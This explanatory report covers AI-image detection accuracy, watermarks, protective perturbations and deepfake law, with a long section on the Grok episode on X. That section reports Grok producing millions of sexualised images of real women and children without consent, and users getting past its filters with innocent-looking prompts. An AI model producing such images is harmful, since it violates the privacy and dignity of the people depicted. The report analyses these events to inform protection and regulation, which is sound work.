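*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou et al., 2026) presents FOX, a detector that did much better on new generators. FOX builds on DINOv3, a general vision model trained to produce similar features for different views of the same picture. The researchers changed only a small part of DINOv3 and trained it briefly on a collection in which 98% of the fakes came from one generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

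A detector that trains for too long on one generator memorises its peculiarities, so it was important to stop training at the right point. Every fine-tuned version had an AUC of about 99.9% on pictures like the training set, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues could not use that score to tell which version would work on other pictures. They instead chose the version that did best on a separate collection. It had an AUC of 99.7% on five older generators that it had not trained on, compared with 95.0% for a version chosen by its score on pictures like the training set.

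On 14 generators released after December 2024, FOX had an average AUC of 93.4%. The paper's headline figure of 97.4% is for a different group of 14, which includes old models such as Stable Diffusion 2. The 93.4% average includes an AUC of only 53.6% on FLUX.2 Klein, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On Adobe's Firefly, the AUC was 90.0%, but the usual threshold of 0.5 was a poor fit and gave an accuracy of 58.7%.

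BitMind also reports strong results for its detector. The company runs a competition that rewards some participants for making fakes that are hard to detect and others for catching them, then builds its product from the results. Miyachi and Uys tested a frozen April 2026 version on 16,068 fakes that participants made in late June and early July, and it caught 92.3% of them. This is good evidence that a detector can stay useful for a couple of months, but the test included no real images, so it didn't measure the false positive rate.

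### How all of these results can be true

These studies mostly tested different detectors. Many of the 15 in the AIGI-26 test were trained on images from old generators, while FOX was trained on images from a recent one. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained four other designs on the same images as FOX, their average AUCs on the 14 newest generators were between 82.5% and 88.8%. Newer training images therefore probably explain much of the gap between FOX and the detectors that failed on AIGI-26. FOX's design and the way the researchers adapted it would explain the rest.

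The studies also used different measures. One art detector had an AUC of 96.6% but missed 43% of fakes, so an AUC of 93.4% does not mean that a detector catches 93.4% of them. Accuracy also depends on the mix of real and fake pictures. Ren and colleagues describe their test sets as balanced, but a score of 3.2% suggests that some were mostly fakes, because a detector that labels everything as real would score 50% on a balanced set.

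Ding and colleagues did not test FOX or BitMind's detector, so it is unclear how either would do on AIGI-26. On current evidence, a well-designed, recently trained detector can recognise pictures from most new generators but may fail completely on a few, and its operator won't know which until somebody collects labelled examples.

### Running a new detector on old pictures

Detectors go out of date, like perturbations, but a platform can update its detector and recheck images it has kept, whereas the owner of a protected photo can't update the copies that other people already have. Suppose someone posts a fake portrait made with a generator released that month, and the platform's detector misses it. Four months later, the platform installs a version trained on that generator's pictures. If it still has the file, it can check the portrait again and may now recognise it as fake.

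Someone who posts a fake is in the same position as Alice with her cloaked photos, because the fake stays the same while anyone who wants to expose it can use technology developed later.

Miyachi and Uys tested three versions of BitMind's detector on the same 25,099 images, in which the fakes came from generators that the oldest version had not trained on. The AUC rose from 84.2% for the November 2025 version to 89.1% for January 2026 and 90.2% for April. The later versions had trained on other images from the same generators, so the gain shows how much updating helps, not how well a detector handles unfamiliar generators. The versions may also have differed in design, so newer training images may not account for the whole gain.

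Even a better detector cannot recover evidence that is no longer in the file, so it may find little to detect if only a blurred or heavily compressed copy of a fake survives. Moderate blur reduced MAFDNet's accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and strong blur reduced it to chance. People can also add perturbations to fakes to get them past detectors. With perturbations as strong as PhotoGuard's, BitMind's AUC fell from 96.9% to 82.1%. But the perturbation does not change once the fake is online, so a later detector may be able to resist it.

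The greatest limit of detection is that it can come too late. Learning in April that a picture was fake can help a court or correct an archive, but it cannot change how people voted the previous December. Detection also does not reach copies in private chats, and some pictures do harm even when everyone knows they are fake.

### A million uploads

How useful a detector is to a platform depends heavily on how many of the uploads are fake. Take again the platform with a million uploads, 1% of them generated, and a detector that catches 90% of fakes with a 5% false positive rate. It raises 9,000 true alarms and 49,500 false ones, so only about 15% of the 58,500 flagged images are fake. In general, if p is the share of uploads that are fake, t the share of fakes caught and f the false positive rate, then:

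share of alarms that are correct = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

The table applies this to a million images. The fourth row uses BitMind's result on Deepfake-Eval-2024, where the detector caught 58% of fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. The last row uses MAFDNet's results on DailyBench.

| Fakes among uploads | Fakes caught | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
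|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 58% | 1% | 5,800 | 9,900 | 37% |
| 1% | 65.3% | 25.7% | 6,530 | 254,430 | 2.5% |

About half the images in many benchmarks are fake, as in the third row, so a detector can look reliable in a test and still produce mostly false alarms on a platform. Accuracy is also a misleading measure there, because a program that labelled every upload as real would be 99% accurate in the first example without catching any fakes.

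The same detector is much more useful on images that people already have reason to suspect. If half of the pictures that users report are fake, 95% of the alarms are correct. But a new detector with the same error rates, run over an archive of ten million old photos that includes 10,000 fakes, would raise 9,000 true alarms and 499,500 false ones.

People can check the flagged images, but at 30 seconds each, the 58,500 in the first example would take about 490 hours. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce the work. If their errors were independent, they would jointly flag 8,100 fakes and 2,475 real images, so 77% of the flagged images would be fake. In practice, a blurry photo may well be misclassified by both, which would make the second detector less useful.

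### Real photographs that detectors called fake

In the spring of 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five commercial detection tools on 15 authentic images related to the war between the United States and Iran (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). ScamAI labelled six of the images as AI-generated, ZeroGPT three, and AI or Not one. Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. Ten of the 75 verdicts (13.33%) were false positives.

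Fifteen images are too few to rank the tools with confidence. A tool that wrongly flags 18% of real photos would get all 15 right about one time in 20. Blachez and colleagues also used AI to change what the photos showed, for example by adding smoke over a nuclear facility. The two tools with no false positives missed more of these fakes than any other tool. Sightengine caught only five of the 15, while AI or Not caught all of them.

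The tools also disagreed about what counts as AI-generated. When Blachez and colleagues used AI only to improve the lighting and blur the background, some tools flagged 27% of the pictures and one flagged 93%. People who ask whether a photo is "real" usually want to know whether the event happened, and they can't tell that from these percentages.

Photographers who work in conflict zones are more likely than studio portrait photographers to have real images labelled as fake. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can cause errors, and that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. FOX labelled one real photo as fake because of motion blur and another because of grain from low light.

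Wrongly labelling a real image as AI-generated can damage the reputation of whoever posted it and give others an excuse to deny what it shows. After rumours that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been killed, he posted a video of himself in a café. Hive rated the clip 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and social media users cited the result as proof that he was dead. Comparisons with other footage of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. An ordinary person who posts evidence of a crime may not have journalists to check it, as Netanyahu did.

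### Marks placed in advance

Provenance marks are a compromise between disruption and passive detection. Someone has to add them before a picture circulates, but they serve as evidence afterwards, giving an investigator something more specific to check than general signs of AI.

A signed record is a statement attached to an image file, for instance about which camera took the photo. Its digital signature shows whether anyone has changed the statement or the picture since it was signed. For the war photographer, such a record would be strong evidence against a false positive. But it is stored separately from the pixels, so it is easily lost. Taking a screenshot removes it, for example. Ding and colleagues also removed any such records when they prepared their benchmark, because they copied the pixels of every image into a new file.

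A watermark is a pattern in an image's pixels. *All in One* explains that a watermark's designers have to decide what should destroy it. A robust watermark should survive ordinary processing and a face swap, so that people can still trace the picture's source. A semi-fragile watermark should survive compression but break when someone manipulates the face, so a broken mark is evidence of tampering if an investigator knows the picture had one.

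LIDMark, the method in *All in One*, uses a robust watermark for both purposes. Software finds 68 points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth, and hides their coordinates in the picture together with a 16-bit identifier. An investigator can later compare the hidden coordinates with the current positions of those points. For example, the watermark might put one corner of the mouth 40% of the way across the picture and 70% of the way down, while software now finds it at 46% and 72%. If the points around the eyes have hardly moved, someone has probably altered the mouth. The watermark changes a typical pixel by less than 2 levels out of 255, a smaller change than most of the face protections that Baek and colleagues tested make.

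The check can miss some fakes, though. An edit that changes only a person's clothes doesn't move the points on the face. For face swaps, LIDMark marks the target picture, not the source, so if someone pastes a woman's face onto another body, the watermark in her own photo probably won't carry over to the fake. A perturbation in that photo could still help her.

The identifier is also only 16 bits long. That allows 65,536 values, so in a collection of about 300 pictures, two are more likely than not to share one. If a service had issued 10,000 identifiers and the software read random bits from unmarked pictures, about 15% of them would seem to match an identifier. A longer identifier would solve this and give watermarks an advantage over passive detectors, because watermark designers could calculate the rate of chance matches in advance instead of estimating false positives from photos that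 may not resemble the ones people post.

However, watermarks can be removed, and like perturbations, they cannot be updated once a picture is online. In tests by Pleimling and colleagues, ordinary image models erased some watermarks from every picture. Visible marks can be even easier to remove. NewsGuard cropped them off pictures it had edited with Google's Gemini.

Companies can also mark everything their generators produce. Finding such a mark is strong evidence that a picture is AI-generated, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that it is real. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture is fake. If 60% of fakes and no real photos carry a readable mark, and she finds none, the chance that it is fake falls only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. If cropping, deliberate removal and open-weight models that never add a mark reduce the share of marked fakes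 to 30%, the chance falls only to about 41%. She then has to rely on a passive detector again, along with the picture's history and what the people in it can tell her.

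## Sexualised images made with Grok on X

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used its AI assistant, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of real people, largely women and children, into sexualised images. Researchers mostly test detectors and protective perturbations on benchmark images, but the Grok episode gives some idea of how much either could do against very large-scale misuse.

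### The edit button and the restrictions

X and xAI, the company that makes Grok, have belonged to the same group since March 2025. People could use Grok in a chat inside X, in a separate app or website, or by tagging @Grok in a thread on X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law, explains that pictures from the chat and the app stayed private unless the user shared them, while @Grok's replies in public threads were public by default.

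@Grok had been able to edit pictures since about April 2025, and a model introduced in July was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and post the result on X without first having to save the original and find an editing tool.

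The companies told the Commissioner that they learned of the sexualised images on 28 December. That day, @Grok posted an apology for one that showed two young girls. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who runs xAI and owns X through it, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

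X limited Grok's image creation to certain paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, it said nobody, paying or not, could use @Grok to alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, this rule applied everywhere, while a wider ban on generating such images applied only where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

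### How many images

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed @Grok's posts over 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues used one AI model to identify women in 525,000 images and another to classify whether the images were sexual, then checked some of the results by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts were sexualised images of women.

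The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and counted men and children too. It classed 12,995 of the images as sexualised and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The hourly rates below for the last two estimates are each total divided by the number of hours in its period.

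| Estimate by | Period | Sexualised share | Total | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | not reported | about 160,000 | 6,700 |
| New York Times (women only) | 31 December to 8 January | 41% | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 65% | 3.0 million | 11,400 |

The estimates are closer than the totals suggest, since they cover different periods and different groups of people. The sampling error on the Center's 65% is less than one percentage point, because the sample had 20,000 images. The Center's definition affects the figure more, as it includes people in swimwear. Neither the Center nor the Times describes checking whether the person in a picture was real or had agreed to the edit, so the totals are not counts of victims. Some pictures may show invented people, and one woman may appear in many.

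The Center's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error.

The Privacy Commissioner took no position on the exact number. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar figure for its app and website. The 126 posts include only those that Canadians saw and reported and X accepted as violations, so the figure is little help in checking the worldwide estimates.

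### Harm without deception

People reading these threads would have learned almost nothing from a perfect AI-image detector, because the pictures came from an account everyone knew was an AI tool, often directly below the request. One woman wrote to Grok on 5 January, "I didn't give you my permission", and asked it to delete the picture. Her objection would apply even if every viewer knew the picture was fake.

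The Commissioner's legal reasoning does not depend on deception either, because under Canadian law an image of an identifiable person is that person's information, whether or not what it shows is real. The report lists reputational, psychological and financial harm, including sexual extortion and lost job opportunities.

Labels have the same limitation as detectors. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Readers could already tell from the account name that images in @Grok's replies were AI-generated, so a label would have repeated what they knew.

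Detection becomes more useful when a picture leaves the thread. Someone can make an image privately, download it and send it to the employer of the woman it shows without saying where it came from. Proof that it is fake could then save her job or weaken a blackmailer's threat, though it would not undo the humiliation. Police who find a sexual image of a child also need to know whether to look for a child who was physically abused.

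Classifiers that detect sexualised content could have done much more. The Times used two AI models to find sexualised images of women among Grok's posts, without checking whether the images were generated. X could have run a similar check on @Grok's replies before posting them, as part of a refusal system.

### Protective perturbations on Grok

The edit button worked on pictures that were already on X. A perturbation could therefore have helped only if the owner had added it before posting the picture, often years before the button existed. It would also have had to survive X's resizing and compression and work against a closed model that the owner could not inspect.

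The closest published test is in *MIRAGE*, which ran 148 protected pictures through Grok in June 2026. PhotoGuard stopped 2% of the edits, and the best of the other older methods stopped 7.4%. There is no figure for unprotected pictures, so Grok may have failed at even those few edits without the protection. MIRAGE's own method, which makes a provider's safety filter reject an innocent photo, stopped 94%.

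MIRAGE protected pictures much better when it was allowed to change them more. In a test on 48 photos of people, Grok refused every edit when MIRAGE could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 255. It refused 77% of edits when the limit was 8 levels and 23% when it was 4. Cropping the pictures to a square reduced refusals at the 16-level limit to 75%. Protecting each picture took 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics card, so an album of 50 would take more than 12 hours.

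These tests used xAI's paid service for software developers, with harmless instructions such as moving a person into an office. No published test appears to cover the @Grok account or the edit button on X, or any request to sexualise a photo. MIRAGE also came out five months after the episode, so anyone who wanted to protect their photos in December 2025 had only the older methods, which barely worked on Grok in June.

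It is also uncertain whether MIRAGE would have worked on Grok in January. The method relies on the provider strictly filtering sexual images, and the episode happened because xAI's safeguards against sexual content were inadequate. Grok's filter may have been stricter with uploaded photos than with requests, but nobody outside the company measured this at the time.

MIRAGE has one practical advantage over Fawkes and Glaze. The owner can submit a protected photo to a commercial editor before posting it and see whether the service refuses to edit it. But a later update to the service could change the result.

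### Refusal by the provider

A company that refuses to sexualise photos of real people protects everyone whose pictures reach its service, including people who have never used X and people whose photos have been online for years. Those people don't have to do anything, and the company can improve its filter after each failure. This gives people much of what PhotoGuard's creators wanted from developers, without perturbing the photos.

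X's restrictions probably had a large effect on what @Grok posted. The Commissioner cites samples by AI Forensics, a non-profit, in which more than half of the images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%. However, counts of public posts don't measure how many people moved to Grok's app or website.

Filters that check only the words of a request are easy to get around. X and xAI said that users had produced sexualised images with instructions that looked innocent. Checking the finished picture as well makes the filters harder to evade, and commercial image editors already screen both the input and the output, according to the MIRAGE paper.

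A provider could go further and refuse most edits to images of real people. This would close gaps like the leotards and swimsuits, but it would also stop someone from brightening a family portrait. A narrower rule could allow changes to light and background while refusing changes to bodies and clothes. It would still allow harmful edits that don't change the body or clothes, such as placing a person at a crime scene.

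Reports of failures continued after January. A February Reuters investigation, cited in *MIRAGE*, found that Grok sometimes produced sexualised images even when told that the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still on the platform.

Also in June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) announced that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards. The companies disagreed, arguing that users are primarily responsible for what they generate. The Commissioner had recommended suspending the tool until safeguards were in place, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. By the time of the report, the companies had added several layers of protection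 but had not shown that these worked, so the Commissioner left the complaint unresolved. Reuters' *Musk’s Grok accused of violating Canadian privacy laws on deepfakes* (2026) notes that the office cannot order changes or impose fines.

The EU has made safeguards a legal condition of selling such systems. Its ban on AI "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the deal reached in May covers systems built to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and general systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent such content. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these measures.

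The second part of the ban matters most for a general assistant like Grok, but it came almost a year after the episode. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Europe already had a law that should have helped. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, yet none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The European Commission was still investigating X in early December 2026.

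Vergnolle asks whether enforcing existing rules would do more than adding new ones. Earlier enforcement might well have prompted X to assess the edit button before launching it. But the Digital Services Act applies to Grok through its connection with X, whereas the new ban also covers undressing apps unconnected to any social network.

### Digital fingerprints and removal duties

Once a harmful picture is online, platforms can find copies using a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the picture that is nearly the same for near-identical copies. A simple program might shrink the picture to 8 by 8 grey cells, then write 1 for each cell brighter than the average and 0 for the others. Compressing the picture might change two or three of the 64 digits, so the platform treats slightly different codes as a match.

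If a platform treats codes that differ in up to 10 digits as a match, two random codes will match about once in 100 million comparisons. A platform that checks each upload against a million stored codes would then get about one false match per 100 uploads, so it needs longer codes, a stricter limit or human review.

Fingerprints can protect a victim's privacy during the search. StopNCII, a free service for adults, computes the fingerprint on the person's own device, so participating platforms receive the fingerprint but not the picture. Like the nudity check, matching works equally well for real and generated images.

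It does little to stop new ones, however. Grok produces a different picture each time it edits the same photo, so a fingerprint of one may not match the next. The victim also has to know that a picture exists before she can report it. A provider could instead store fingerprints of photos whose owners do not want them edited, and refuse to edit any photo that matches. This would protect copies already online, which no perturbation can do, although cropping or mirroring a photo might prevent a match.

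The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Its removal rules took effect in May 2026, after the worst of the Grok episode. Platforms must now remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. At the rate Oh measured, Grok could have posted about 320,000 more sexualised images in those 48 hours. The Act defines intimate images by nudity and sexual acts, so many of Grok's pictures of people in bikinis or underwear would probably fall outside it.

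The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering intimate image abuse, and to remove it swiftly once they know about it. AI-generated posts fall under the same rules as posts made by people, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. The platform's duty therefore largely doesn't depend on whether an image is AI-generated, which is what a detector checks.

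Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its last update on 14 October, when the regulator narrowed it to illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to have a service blocked. Separately, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

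### When no provider will cooperate

All these controls work only if the company cooperates or a regulator can compel it to. Dedicated undressing services earn money from the edits that Grok was supposed to refuse. The day after the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular such sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but people whose photos are online are exposed until somebody enforces it. Someone who runs an open-weight editor at home can make the same edits without a provider.

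This is the best case for individual protection, because a perturbation does not need the operator's cooperation. In tests by Grebe and colleagues on FLUX.2, an open-weight editor, VETO cut the success rate from 79% to under 1% for edits within the original scene, and from 83% to 6% for edits that moved the subject to a new scene. VETO changed no pixel by more than 4 levels. The protection also worked on modified versions of the same editor without being recomputed, which would help against an undressing service built on a public model.

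Abdel Magid and colleagues report a similar result for their copying defence on FLUX Kontext, another open-weight editor. On BodyBench, one of their test sets, 5.1% of edits succeeded, compared with 24.9% for the next best method. Both results are much better than those of older tools on Grok, but in both studies the researchers knew which editor they had to protect against. VETO's test set covers general editing, defamation and graphic violence, but has no category for sexualised edits.

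An owner might combine this approach with MIRAGE. Its developers added a perturbation with both aims to a few pictures. Commercial services refused to edit them, and a local open-weight editor produced damaged results. The developers give examples but no success rates, and the owner would have to know in advance which local editor someone would use.

Someone who wants to undress a classmate in a photo may not know how to remove a perturbation, but the operator of an undressing service can do it for every customer. Zhao and colleagues assume that a misuser can train a purification model on ordinary public pictures without knowing how the protection works. An operator could train one such model and run every upload through it, and would have a financial reason to do so once customers were disappointed with the results from protected photos. While few people protect their photos, operators may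 not bother, which makes the protection more useful to those who do.

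## Who may protect a picture, and whose consent counts

Jonas, a photographer, takes a portrait of Maria. She pays for it and gives a copy to her employer, which posts it on a social network. Someone could now use the portrait to make a fake picture of her or to train an image model. Jonas, Maria and the employer could each have added a perturbation before the portrait went online, but they have different rights in the portrait.

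### Copyright, likeness, personal data and the platform's licence

Copyright in a commissioned portrait usually belongs to the photographer unless a contract transfers it. Jonas therefore decides who may copy the file, and Maria may use it only in the ways he has licensed. Some countries limit the photographer's control. The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* explains that a photographer in Denmark may not publish a commissioned portrait without the consent of whoever commissioned it. This rule protects Maria because she ordered the picture. If her employer had ordered it, the employer would hold this veto, even though the picture shows Maria.

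Danish courts have long held that nobody may use a picture of someone commercially without that person's consent, so an advertiser would need Maria's agreement as well as Jonas's.

Data protection law gives her a third kind of claim, since a recognisable portrait is personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes it needs her consent or another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs hers. AI companies can sometimes use that ground to train on personal data without consent. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne declined to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because people could object to the use of their posts.

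The platform relies on the licence in its terms of use. Since November 2024, X's terms have included the right to train AI models on what users post. But the employer can pass on only the rights it has. If Jonas licensed the portrait only for a staff page and social media posts, the employer had no right to license it for training, whatever terms it accepted. The platform cannot easily know this, and Jonas may never find out that the portrait was used.

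| Who | What they control | May they add a perturbation? | May they authorise AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | Copying and editing of the photo | Yes, unless his contract with Maria rules it out | Of the photo, but not of Maria's likeness |
| Maria | Her likeness and personal data | If her licence allows edits | Of her likeness, but not of the photo |
| Employer | What Jonas and Maria have allowed | If its licence allows edits | Only with permission from both |
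| Platform | What the employer was able to license | If its terms allow changes to uploads | Only within that licence |

Contracts and national law can change any of these answers. No court appears to have decided a dispute over a protective perturbation, so the third column is inferred from ordinary copyright rules.

Jonas might object if Maria or her employer altered his work. Many countries give authors a moral right to oppose changes that harm their honour or reputation. A change of 4 levels out of 255 would hardly do that, but blotches on the skin might, especially if his name is under the picture.

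Maria has better reasons to object to what Jonas adds. For example, a platform's filter might restrict a post protected with MIRAGE. That would affect her and her employer, and she may not know that the picture was altered. A photographer should ask the sitter before using such a tool, even where copyright law does not require it. Fawkes raises a similar question because it borrows strangers' features without asking them, and a recogniser could in principle mistake one of them for the user.

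### Denmark's bill on imitations

Denmark is trying to give everyone a right against realistic digital imitations of themselves. Nine parties agreed on the plan in June 2025. In February 2026, the European Commission commented on a draft that was meant to take effect on 1 July, according to its *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). No law was in place by that date. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October and hoped it would apply from the turn of the year. Parliament still had to approve it, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

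Section 73a, the central provision of the draft sent to the Commission, would require a person's consent before anyone could make available to the public a realistic digital imitation of their appearance, voice, way of moving or other physical characteristics. The right would cover everyone, including foreigners, and last until 50 years after the year of their death. A separate provision would protect artists' performances. The October bill may differ from this draft on some points.

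"Realistic" means that people could confuse the imitation with the real person. According to the ministry, a portrait that only adds discreet fangs or elven ears might still be confusing, while one with neon green skin and pink eyes probably would not. A digital drawing or painting of Maria would normally fall outside the rule, as would most imitations clearly labelled as digital.

This last limit matters for cases like Grok's. People who saw Grok's replies on X knew that an AI tool had made them, so a publisher could argue that there was no risk of confusion. The Danish criminal code covers some of these cases, because it already punishes people who produce or unjustifiably share sexual material that improperly manipulates someone's appearance. But a clearly labelled, humiliating, non-sexual picture might be lawful under section 73a even if Maria hated it.

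The draft also regulates only publication. Section 73a would not stop anyone from fine-tuning a model on Maria's portrait, or from making a realistic imitation of her and showing it at a private party. An imitation sent only to her employer would probably not be covered either, because one recipient is not the general public. A perturbation, if it works, acts before publication, so it affects both private and public fakes.

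The exception for satire has drawn more criticism. The draft permits imitations that are mainly caricature, parody, social criticism or the like, unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the October bill in similar terms. Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a written question to the minister, cites a concern from Justitia, a Danish legal think tank, that Danish law does not clearly define misinformation. Without a clear definition, satirists could not be sure in advance whether the exception covered their work.

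Somebody turned a photo from Stampe's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told B.T. that she found this very intrusive, even if the video says at the end that it is satire. The notified draft would usually allow a clearly marked imitation, but a notice that appears only at the end may not be clear enough, since many viewers will have stopped watching by then. Stampe expects the courts to decide such cases.

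The draft is firmer about consent. Maria would have to give voluntary, specific and informed consent through a statement or a clear action. She could withdraw it for future publications at any time, although she might still owe compensation under a contract. Whoever published the imitation would have to prove that she had consented, and could not do so by showing that her portrait was online without a perturbation.

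Section 73a carries no criminal penalty. Maria could claim compensation, even from someone who published the imitation by accident, but the ministry's main aim is to have imitations removed. An imitation that breaks the rule is illegal content, and the Digital Services Act sets out how people can report such content and how platforms must respond.

### Is copyright the right place for a face?

Some scholars support Denmark's aim but not its method. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) argue that copyright exists to encourage creative work, and that a face is not a work. A parliamentary question (Folketinget, *Spørgsmål 26*) cites a similar objection from Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright professor, that copyright is designed to help people share and exploit creative material through licences, whereas Denmark's aim is to stop sharing.

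The ministry replies that the Copyright Act already governs much of the material used to make imitations, and that performers need closely related rights. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the rules together, but it does not show that only copyright would get the pictures removed. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) points out that the Digital Services Act covers whatever EU or national law makes illegal, so a privacy statute with the same prohibition could lead to the same removals.

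Copyright owners routinely sell or license their rights, and the draft lets people transfer the right to use an imitation by agreement. The draft limits the danger by letting them withdraw consent and by keeping ordinary people's likenesses out of collective licensing, in which an organisation grants permission on behalf of a whole group. The critics' worry would become more serious if a later amendment removed those limits.

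Cyprus added a comparable right to its copyright law in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. France and Italy have used criminal law instead. Maria's rights in Europe will therefore depend partly on where she can bring a claim.

### The American proposal

The closest US proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which would give each person a federal property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, as Donaldson (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. Six days later it joined the list of bills awaiting a full Senate vote (BillTrack50, 2026). When Donaldson wrote, the House committee had not yet taken up the companion bill.

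The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) applies at an earlier stage than Denmark's draft, because a person can be liable for producing an unauthorised replica as well as for distributing one. Its definition of a replica refers to a highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person. An "AI-generated" label does not make Maria less identifiable, so it might be a weaker defence than in Denmark. The exclusions include news reporting, parody and criticism, but some senators still doubted that the bill protected legitimate speech well enough.

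The two proposals also treat permission differently. A US licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years during the person's life, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026). Suppose Maria's employer wants an AI version of her to present training videos. A vague line in her employment contract would probably not count as valid consent under either proposal. If she signed a specific licence and changed her mind after a year, the Danish draft would let her withdraw consent for new videos, but a US licence could remain in force for up to ten years.

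Maria could also have trouble keeping a replica offline. If she asked a platform to take it down, the person who posted it could send a counter-notice claiming that she had agreed to it or that it was parody. The platform would then put the picture back unless someone filed a lawsuit within 14 days. Unlike a film star, who already has lawyers, Maria would have to find one in that time. A knowingly false counter-notice would carry a penalty of at least $25,000, which should deter some people, though probably not an anonymous harasser abroad.

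### Does a perturbation refuse consent?

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works, including artwork, that they can lawfully access in order to extract patterns from them. The directive calls this text and data mining. Rightholders can reserve their works from this use, in which case mining them requires permission. The reservation must be express and made "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online. Research organisations that mine for scientific purposes have a separate exception, which applies even to reserved works.

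Scholars still dispute how far the rule covers the training of generative models, but the EU's AI Act is written on the assumption that it applies. The Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations of rights, using state-of-the-art technology.

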